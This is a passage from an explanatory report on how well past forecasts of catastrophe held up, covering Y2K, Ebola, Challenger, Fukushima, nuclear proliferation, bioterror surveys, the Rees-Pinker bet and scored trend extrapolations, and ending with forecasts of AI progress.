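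- **Late starters got the work done cheaply.** In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and forecasters expected more than $4 by 1998. Automated tools cut the price to a few cents instead. Early starters had also found out which equipment was safe, so others did not have to test it again.
- **Italy and Spain did more than people noticed.** The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that their governments were quiet about the problem but their large companies were not.

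The fall in costs is the best of these, because it means the spending index exaggerates the gap in actual repairs. But it cannot explain why small businesses and schools that did nothing reopened in January with few problems. Most of them could correct errors as they appeared, a strategy Quiggin calls "fix on failure".

The forecast of collapse depended on the chips failing. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3% of them would. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Ordinary software faults were more serious. In a comment on *Y2K*, Quiggin's blog post for the 25th anniversary, an engineer who had worked on laboratory software recalls finding faults that would have affected pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin agrees that such systems needed repair, but objects to the checking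 of microwave ovens.

Quiggin also explains why so few managers resisted the expense. A manager who recommended waiting would take the blame for any failure, while one who recommended checking everything could credit the checks if nothing failed.

### Ebola in West Africa

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), which projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 without further action or changes in behaviour. Meltzer and colleagues believed that officials were recording only two in five cases, and adjusting for this raised the projection to 1.4 million. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with about 28,600 recorded cases.

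Those totals are not directly comparable, since only the larger one includes unrecorded cases. A better comparison comes from the CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015), which set the uncorrected projections beside the cases recorded by 27 December 2014:

| Country | Projected without further action | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

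The projection for Liberia was 28 times too high, and the one for Sierra Leone was too low even though help had arrived there.

The model's long-range figures were fragile because they depended heavily on the share of patients in safer settings. The model assumed that a patient at home without isolation infected 0.3 people a day for six days, or 1.8 in total. A patient in a treatment unit, or at home with precautions and a safe burial, infected between 0.1 and 0.2. When the projection began, about 18% of Liberian patients were in one of these safer settings, so the average patient infected about 1.5 others and the epidemic grew. At roughly 50%, the average falls to one, below which the epidemic shrinks. At 70%, it falls to about 0.65. A change in how families nursed and buried their relatives could therefore turn rapid growth into decline within weeks.

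Meltzer and colleagues wrote that projections of about three months might be more appropriate than longer ones, and that the high figures would become "very unlikely" once the planned response was in place. Many news reports gave the 1.4 million figure without that condition. The team's short-range forecasts, for about two weeks ahead, were within 9% of the recorded cases in both countries. *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* also showed no sign of a peak before the end of 2014, and found that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to stop the spread.

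The CDC's projection cannot have started the decline in Liberia, because weekly cases there peaked in mid-September, just before the CDC published it. The treatment units that the US military built there opened from November onwards and treated only 28 Ebola patients. By then, Liberians had already changed how they handled the sick and the dead, and local and foreign health workers had been isolating patients for months. Those measures worked. Cases fell in Lofa County, in northern Liberia, after treatment beds and community campaigns arrived. In Nigeria, where a traveller brought the virus to Lagos in July 2014, health workers traced his contacts quickly and the outbreak ended at 20 cases. Such action almost certainly prevented a much larger epidemic, though nobody knows how much larger, and the CDC's projection contributed little to that.

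### Telling an averted disaster from a false alarm

Two questions can help explain why a predicted disaster did not come: whether anyone measured the mechanism independently of the trend, and whether places that failed to act suffered more.

| Warning | Independent measurement | Places that did little | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Laboratory reaction rates, and flights into the ozone hole | None, since all countries share one atmosphere | Averted |
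| Year 2000: wrong records and payments | Programmers found the faults in working systems | Small errors, soon fixed | Partly averted, often at too high a price |
| Year 2000: collapse of infrastructure | Chip tests found almost no failures | No serious failures | False alarm |
| Ebola | Infection rates from this and earlier outbreaks | Faster spread where patients stayed at home without isolation | Averted, but the size is unknown |

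Ehrlich forecast famine without any measurement showing that crop yields could not rise. Births fell even in countries without the forceful programmes he wanted.

Comparing places that acted with places that did not is the more persuasive test, but it is impossible for global hazards. For ozone, scientists have to use a simulation instead, which is trustworthy only because its chemistry also accounts for the hole they observed. The comparison is also weaker when one country's work protects another. If Italy escaped the year 2000 fault by using American repair tools, its experience is not evidence of what would have happened had nobody acted. A measured mechanism establishes only that harm is possible. The two-digit fault existed in every country, but knowing this was not enough to predict whether it would stop a power station or misprint a bus ticket.

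### Three reassurances that failed

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who knew as much about the atomic nucleus as anyone alive, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because splitting atoms used much more energy than it produced. Physicists split atoms by firing protons at them, and although a hit released far more energy than the proton carried, the positively charged nucleus repels protons, so fewer than one in a million hit one.

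Rutherford was right about that process. But neutrons, which his colleague James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so they can enter a nucleus easily. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and within weeks thought of a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Szilard did not yet know of an element that would do this. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

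NASA's managers had plenty of data about the space shuttle, and they misread it. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer at the launch site, had counted 121 failures in almost 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

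Managers also appealed to the shuttle's record of 24 flights without a loss. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% (0.99²⁴) if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, so the record gave little reason to prefer one estimate over the other.

Damage on the flights was better evidence than the bare count, and it was alarming. On some flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On one, the erosion reached a third of the depth that had caused a ring to fail in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam on a new bridge, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. He found the same reasoning applied to the main engines, where turbine blades had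 cracked and NASA kept its claim of safety by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before had been much colder than the night before any earlier launch. Engineers at the booster manufacturer had advised against launching because cold rubber is stiff and seals badly. The shuttle fleet eventually flew 135 times and lost two vehicles, a rate of about 1 in 68.

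TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, underestimated how high a tsunami could reach there. When it applied to build the plant in the 1960s, it planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the highest recorded nearby, caused by a 1960 earthquake in Chile. By 2009 it had raised the figure to about 6 metres. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached about 14 metres. It flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

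TEPCO had relied on a few centuries of written records, which contained no giant earthquake off that stretch of coast. Geologists had found older evidence farther north, where a huge tsunami in 869 had carried sand far inland. A government panel had warned in 2002 that a major earthquake could strike anywhere along the offshore trench. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers applied that assumption and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumption and asked a professional society to study it, and they had not raised the plant's defences when the tsunami came.

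The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres up the coast and closer to the earthquake, shows what the precaution was worth. It was hit by a wave of about 13 metres. Its builders had put it nearly 15 metres above the sea, much higher than early estimates suggested was necessary, and its reactors shut down safely. If the wave had struck only Onagawa, critics could have called the extra height a waste of money.

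### Where the errors differ

Rutherford, NASA's managers and TEPCO each applied a record without a disaster to conditions it did not cover. Rutherford's experience was mostly with charged particles. Earlier shuttles had launched in warmer weather. TEPCO's records were too short to include an earthquake that might come once in a thousand years. Von Foerster and Ehrlich also applied a record to conditions it did not cover, so the failed warnings and the failed reassurances share this error.

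Forecasters whose warnings failed left out something that slows a growing problem, such as smaller families, better seeds or safer burials. These responses usually take time and involve millions of people, and some were already under way when the forecasters wrote. When reassurances failed, the forecaster had overlooked something that starts a disaster, such as a chain reaction or a stiff rubber seal, and that could do its damage before anyone had time to respond. Experts who underestimated the progress of AI made a different kind of error, because they saw the trend but misjudged its speed.

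A long safe record can still be good evidence if it covers the conditions being forecast. In 1999, Quiggin and a few others predicted that the year 2000 fault would do little harm. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, so their software was handling the new dates. Consultants at the Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of all failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, so Quiggin expected none to fail in 2000, even without more repairs. NASA's managers argued similarly from their 24 flights, but none of those flights had tested the seals in such cold.

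## How have forecasts of nuclear and biological attack turned out?

Warnings about nuclear and biological attack are the closest precedents for today's warnings about AI. In both fields, forecasters watched a dangerous capability spread and inferred that someone would soon use it. The capability often spread more slowly than they expected, and attacks have been much rarer than they feared.

### The spread of the bomb

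In December 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that governments would either agree to restrict nuclear weapons or face a faster arms race. In the arms race, China and several other countries would have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty unless governments agreed to the restrictions. He reasoned statistically that if enough countries make enough weapons, one will go off through accident, folly or madness.

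Governments mostly did not do what Snow asked. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, but kept testing underground. The world's stock of warheads roughly doubled during the 1960s, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Snow was right about accidents too. Less than a month after his speech, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had kept one from exploding.

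Apart from tests, no nuclear weapon went off in the ten years Snow gave, and none has since. An argument that something must happen eventually isn't enough to predict when. If the chance of an explosion is 1% a year, one will almost certainly happen eventually, but the average wait is 100 years, and the chance of getting through any given decade without one is about 90%.

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. He said a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested what it called a peaceful device the year before. There are now nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and took them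 apart, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell went further than either man. In 1963 he put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving to the end of the century. That is equivalent to a constant risk of 3.7% a year over 37 years. Humanity's survival is evidence against Russell's estimate but does not refute it, because he gave survival a one in four chance.

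Experts were still overestimating the spread of nuclear weapons forty years later. The US senator Richard Lugar, who had helped create a programme to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, polled specialists in late 2004 and early 2005 and published their answers in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005). On average they expected four new nuclear states within ten years and 7.5 within twenty. Only North Korea has acquired nuclear weapons since, with a first test in 2006. Just three of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question expected fewer than two new nuclear states.

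### Why has nobody used one since 1945?

The usual answer is deterrence, the idea that a government will not attack first if it expects nuclear retaliation. That fits the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union fought only through allies and proxies. It does not explain why the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons against opponents that had none. Some scholars conclude that a moral taboo has also restrained governments.

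Treaties and diplomacy better explain the small number of nuclear states. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most members promise not to build the bomb and accept inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, all have nuclear weapons. This pattern is weak evidence that the treaty works, because a government that wanted a bomb had good reason not to sign. South Korea and Taiwan are stronger evidence for diplomacy, because both had begun secret weapons work and gave it up under American pressure. Kennedy's forecast was therefore partly self-defeating, since he had made it conditional on the failure of such efforts.

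A third view is that the danger was never as large as people thought. John Mueller has long argued that most governments saw little use for such an expensive weapon. Sweden, for instance, could have built one but decided it would be safer without it. If many countries were like Sweden, Kennedy was wrong because he treated the ability to build a bomb as a sign of wanting one.

The last explanation is luck. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

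Historians disagree about how close Petrov's false alarm came to causing a war. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and Soviet leaders would also have checked ground radar, which showed nothing. But deterrence does not protect against a false report of an attack, and the fear it relies on makes such a report more dangerous. Nobody knows how many alarms like this the world could go through before one led to war, so we can't tell how much of the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is due to luck.

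### Cheap DNA and the attacks that did not follow

Forecasters of biological attack could extend a measured trend, the cost of reading DNA (sequencing), which has fallen about as fast as any cost on record. The astronomer Martin Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, contrasts the $3 billion budget of the project that first read the human genome with a price of under $1,000 twenty years later. This comparison overstates the fall because the budget also paid for years of research. Reading a genome with 2001 methods would have cost closer to $100 million. Even so, the price fell about 100,000-fold in under two decades, halving roughly every 13 months.

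The cost of writing DNA, or making it to order, is more relevant to weapons and has fallen much less. It went from several dollars per letter around 2000 to less than ten cents by the late 2010s. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had made the extinct horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. The work cost about $100,000, according to Transformer. Horsepox is harmless to people but related to smallpox, and some scientists questioned whether the team should have done the work or published it.

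Many people inferred from these prices that attacks would multiply. That inference assumes that price was what had kept more people from being able to attack, and that the newcomers would be as willing to attack as the people who already had the ability. On those assumptions, if cheaper DNA makes a hundred times more people able to attack, attacks become a hundred times more frequent.

Neither assumption has much support. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, so the number of trained people has grown steadily. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the magazine that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, researchers would find it hard to detect a modest rise in the rate of attacks, though they would notice a hundredfold rise.

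### The 2005 survey and the 2008 commission

Lugar sent his survey to 132 experts on national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. The group included former cabinet members, diplomats, weapons inspectors and scientists. He asked for the probability of four kinds of attack anywhere in the world:

| Type of attack | Within 5 years: median (average) | Within 10 years: median (average) |
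|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Major biological terrorism, with numerous deaths | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Major chemical terrorism, with numerous deaths | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| "Dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that none of the four types of attack had happened in nearly twenty years. That finding is debatable for chemical attacks. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine in 2007, and some killed dozens of people, but mostly through the blast. Lugar did not specify in his question whether such an attack would count.

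Booker and colleagues call the survey's predictive ability poor, partly because so few respondents answered zero. This test is too harsh, because a person who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) made a similar mistake when it suggested that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid.

If the five-year risk of a biological attack had stayed at the median estimate of 10%, the chance of twenty years without one would have been 66% (0.9⁴). The absence of an attack is therefore only weak evidence against that estimate. By the same method, treating the four kinds of attack as independent, the chance of twenty years without any of them was only about 7%. At least some of the estimates were probably too high, most likely the one for a dirty bomb.

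Lugar also reported that the combined risk of some attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from. Combining the medians as if the four risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, so Lugar may have rounded. But he warned in the same passage that the risks were not independent and that nobody should combine them this way.

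Some answers may not have been estimates. Booker and colleagues found that about 12% of responses fell between 50% and 59%, compared with roughly 4% in the ranges on either side. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and each such answer raises the average. Lugar had also chosen the respondents himself, and 79% of them thought that their own governments spent too little on stopping the spread of weapons. He told readers that the survey was not a scientific poll, but most later documents that cite it omit that warning.

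In December 2008 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, created by the US Congress, predicted in *World at Risk* that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The commission considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

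The libertarian Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that the commission never explained how it had arrived at "more likely than not", beyond saying that it had talked to many experts. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, also criticised the prediction, according to the Arms Control Association. The commission's forecast is close to the combined five-year risk in Lugar's survey, but the two are not fully independent, because Graham Allison of Harvard both answered the survey and sat on the commission.

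By the end of 2013, no terrorist had carried out anything like the attack the commission described. The commission could not easily claim that decisive action had prevented one, because when it repeated its forecast in January 2010, it gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack.

The commission's headline sentence set no minimum number of deaths, so a determined defender could still argue that the forecast came true. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Obama and a senator, though nobody died. The same month, two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon, and prosecutors charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction, because American law applies that term to ordinary bombs. The commission clearly meant something much worse than either attack.

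### Where two biological plots failed

The chain from capability to catastrophe runs through access, intent, success and failed defence. Two well-documented cases broke at different links.

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult whose leader came to believe that an apocalyptic war was approaching. It had thousands of members, a lot of money, and trained scientists, and its legal status as a religion made the police slow to investigate. From 1990 it tried to make biological weapons, and it released what it produced several times in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died as a result. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, killing 14 people in a 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. Transformer reports that the cult had originally planned a much deadlier attack but failed to carry it out.

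Aum had access and plenty of intent, but its biological programme failed to produce a working weapon. Its scientists worked in secret under a leader who rewarded loyalty, and they lacked the practical experience to apply what they had read. Defences did not cause this failure, since the authorities did not know that the biological attacks had taken place.

The anthrax letters of 2001 came much closer to success. Someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher at an army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove that he was the sender. If the FBI was right, the attacker had skills and materials that Aum never acquired. He may not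 have wanted mass deaths, since some of the letters included advice to take penicillin. Anthrax also rarely spreads from person to person, and doctors gave antibiotics to thousands of people who might have been exposed.

Aum lacked skill, and the sender of the anthrax letters probably lacked the wish to kill on a large scale. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they fit Sandberg and Nelson's model, in which a few powerful actors are more dangerous than many weak ones as long as an attack requires many difficult steps. Cheaper DNA would have made little difference in either case, because Aum's scientists were not short of money and the sender of the letters apparently worked with anthrax every day.

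The quiet years after DNA became cheap offer only limited reassurance about AI, because falling prices did not give inexperienced people a biologist's judgement. Those who warn about AI expect it to supply some of the judgement that Aum lacked.

### A $400 bet on a million casualties

Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, started writing about these dangers in 2002. He posted a prediction on the website Long Bets that a single act of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties. They had to occur within six months, and those six months had to begin by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Long Bets lets people bet publicly on the future, with the loser's money going to charity. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet against Rees, with a stake of $400.

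In the statement that the science writer Matt Ridley quotes, Rees expected that by 2020 "thousands – even millions" of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He argued that making a nuclear weapon takes large, conspicuous facilities, while biologists use small equipment with many innocent purposes. He worried less about organised groups than about loners with the mentality of people who write computer viruses, and he expected regulations to work about as well as drug laws. He also argued that because a pathogen can spread around the world, one successful attack would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

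Pinker argued mainly that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a dangerous microbe, and that complicated plots run into accidents, incompetence, informers and surveillance. He also argued that an extreme and specific kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened, and that audiences encourage false alarms by treating pessimists as serious and optimists as naive.

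COVID-19 then passed the threshold on deaths alone. Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so Rees would win only if the virus had come from an attack or an accident, such as a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory in the city where the outbreak began.

The two men discussed the bet by email in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then thought the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men could not rule out a leak, so they immediately agreed to wait. In their joint article that June, they wrote that the bet might never be settled because of the scientific uncertainty and the secrecy of the Chinese authorities.

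In 2022 they agreed on a new rule. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley, who believes there was a leak, checked the list shortly before the deadline and found that none had said so. He predicted that none would. Several had never taken a position, the Chinese agency was unlikely to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed.

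Pinker won under the revised terms because the deadline passed without two such statements. His win is very weak evidence about where the virus came from. Pinker had told Ridley that he would probably win the bet even though he put the chance of a leak at 60%. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak.

Experts still disagree about COVID's origin. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence, but this was an intelligence agency's view and came too late for the bet. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, twenty-three scientists who had advised the World Health Organization found in a 2026 *Nature* article that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin, though they could not be certain without more data.

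### Writing a forecast that someone can settle

Unlike most forecasts of catastrophe, the bet had a date, a number and two willing opponents. It failed because the result depended on a cause that outsiders could not investigate freely. In its *Pandemic series* (2016), the forecasting site Metaculus avoided this problem by asking a narrower question: would there be a reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the United States by 2020? Forecasters gave it a 15% chance, and it resolved as "No". Only reported thefts counted, so nobody had to find out whether a secret one had taken place.

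When a forecast depends on the cause of an event, the forecaster can decide in advance how to settle it if the cause remains uncertain. Rees and Pinker eventually let the agencies decide, but under that rule Pinker won if the agencies said nothing. They could instead have asked a panel of scientists for a probability and divided the money in proportion. If the panel had put the chance of a leak at 40%, Rees's charity would have received $160 and Pinker's $240.

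The bet also doesn't show how confident the two men were. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, explains that the site allows only even odds. Pinker could have accepted those odds whether he thought the chance of disaster was 40% or one in a million. Rees fervently hoped to lose and may have cared more about publicity than about good odds. The phrase "more likely than not" is nearly as vague, since it covers everything from 51% to near certainty.

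A usable version of the commission's forecast might have read:

> There is a 55% chance that, between 1 January 2009 and 31 December 2013, a non-state group will kill at least 100 people with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Deaths from conventional explosives do not count. If the cause is still in dispute at the end of 2015, three named judges will each give a probability, and their average will be the result.

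The number 100 is arbitrary, but any stated number would have settled whether ricin letters that killed no one counted. The condition about acting "decisively" would also need to be made specific, perhaps as a list of measures with a date for each.

The theft of a dangerous microbe is easy to define but far from a million casualties, so a correct forecast about thefts is weak evidence about catastrophe. A forecaster worried about biological attack could write a separate question for each step on the path to mass casualties, such as whether novices can complete a laboratory task, whether police uncover a serious plot, or how quickly health services contain an outbreak. Most of those questions would have answers within a few years, and wrong forecasts would show which part of the argument needed correcting.

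## How accurate are trend extrapolations when they are scored?

Famous forecasts are a poor sample because people remember the spectacular failures and the lucky hits. A fairer test is to take one method, generate every forecast it would have made in the past, and count the errors. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for technology costs.

### Sixty-two technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. They tested six forecasting formulas by hindcasting. For each past year, they fitted a formula to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

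Two of the formulas are well known. In the general form of Moore's law, named after the chip pioneer Gordon Moore, cost falls by the same percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage every time the total number ever made doubles:

Moore: cost = *A* e^(−*at*)

Wright: cost = *B* *x*^(−*w*)

Here *t* is time, *x* is cumulative production, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

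Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They performed alike because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at rate *g*, a cost that falls exponentially over time at rate *a* also follows Wright's law, with exponent *w* = *a*/*g*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. So we can't tell from the historical record whether costs fall because time passes or because people make more, which forecasters would need to know if production of something were about to stop.

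One formula, which combined time and production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Its extra flexibility had let it fit chance patterns in the old data that did not recur. Among the remaining five formulas, the errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

### How far off is a ten-year forecast?

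Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors in trend extrapolations should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock with a permanent effect. A shortage that raises the cost this year therefore also raises the expected cost in every later year.

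A forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes and extends it *t* years ahead. If the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*, they add *K*²*t* to the variance of the forecast error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, and that mistake grows with every year of the forecast, which adds *K*²*t*²/*m*. The total is:

variance of the error in log cost = *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

For solar modules, *K* is about 0.15. With ten years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 10) = 0.45. The standard deviation is the square root, or 0.67 in the natural logarithm of price, which corresponds to a factor of e^0.67, or about two. Solar modules have become roughly 10% cheaper each year, so a module that costs $1 today is forecast to cost 37 cents in ten years, with a typical range of 19 to 72 cents. The actual price should fall outside that range about a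 third of the time.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with nearly 6,400 hindcasts, each using only six years of data to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Their correction for this raises the factor in the example from 2 to about 2.4.

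Even the corrected formula may overstate how accurate the method is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. At horizons beyond about 11 years, the technologies they kept also tended to improve a little more slowly than forecast.

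Fast trends are harder to forecast than slow ones. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year in log terms, but *K* for sequencing was 0.83, more than five times the solar figure. With *t* and *m* again at 10, the expected fall over a decade is about 4,400-fold, and the typical error is a factor of about 40. Such a forecast would correctly predict that sequencing would become far cheaper, but it would be almost useless for setting a budget.

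The formula also shows why it is harder to predict when a cost will reach a given level than whether it will rise or fall. Solar's log cost falls by 0.10 a year, so a forecast that is off by 0.67 in log cost, or about a factor of two in price, could be wrong by nearly seven years about when the price will cross a threshold.

### The solar forecasts that stayed flat

Official forecasters often declined to extend the solar trend. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency's reference scenario projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. The forecast was conditional on governments adopting no new policies. But later editions also projected that yearly installations would level off, and installations kept growing.

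Farmer and Lafond compared a later, more optimistic scenario from the agency with a simple extrapolation. In the agency's scenario, solar panels would generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades, and at that rate it would by 2027 supply 20% of all energy, a much larger total than electricity.

Solar panels generated about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, after doubling their output in three years, so the agency's figure now looks much too low. But solar still supplied only a few per cent of all energy, so the extrapolation was much too high. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does. Their cost forecast has been more accurate. They gave only a 5% chance that solar modules would be more expensive in 2030 than in 2013, and prices have since fallen at least as fast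 as the trend.

Expert forecasts are sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. Here, too, the experts expected a change of direction that the data did not show.

### Scoring the experts

The best-known test of expert judgement is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same, and the experts gave a probability for each. They did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent patterns. They were also no more accurate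 in their own specialities than in other fields.

Tetlock set the questions and kept all the answers, so nobody could avoid a bad score by being vague. Reviews of futurists lack that protection because the futurists chose what to predict, and a reviewer has to decide afterwards which sentences were predictions and whether they came true.

The results depend heavily on those decisions. In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old and clear enough to score. He scored Patrick Dixon at 10%, Ray Kurzweil at 7% and Michio Kaku at 3%. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%, although Luu reached the 7% figure using a list that one of them had cited. Luu also graded some better forecasters for contrast, but he picked them from memory, which he says could bias the comparison.

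Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, was more positive about the record of three science fiction writers who had made predictions 30 or more years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half of theirs right and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky called this record "fine" but admitted that there is no clear standard for what counts as fine. A hit rate means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were, because anyone can score 100% by predicting only what is certain to happen.

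Kurzweil is a useful case because he claims to extrapolate. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would be growing by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu points out that the actual gain was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that growth has been roughly steady or slowing since 1950. Extending the measured trend would have given a much better forecast.

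A complete list gives a fairer sample. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel grade them in 2002, using a method that Open Philanthropy considers reasonable. The panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, compared with about 80% of those in computing and communications. These were the fields with long, steady improvements in cost and performance. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* draws a similar conclusion from the poor record of breakthroughs picked by MIT's *Technology Review*, and suggests watching for components that are already improving rapidly.

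### AI forecasts three years out and one year out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. On three test benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave them 24.6%. AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%.

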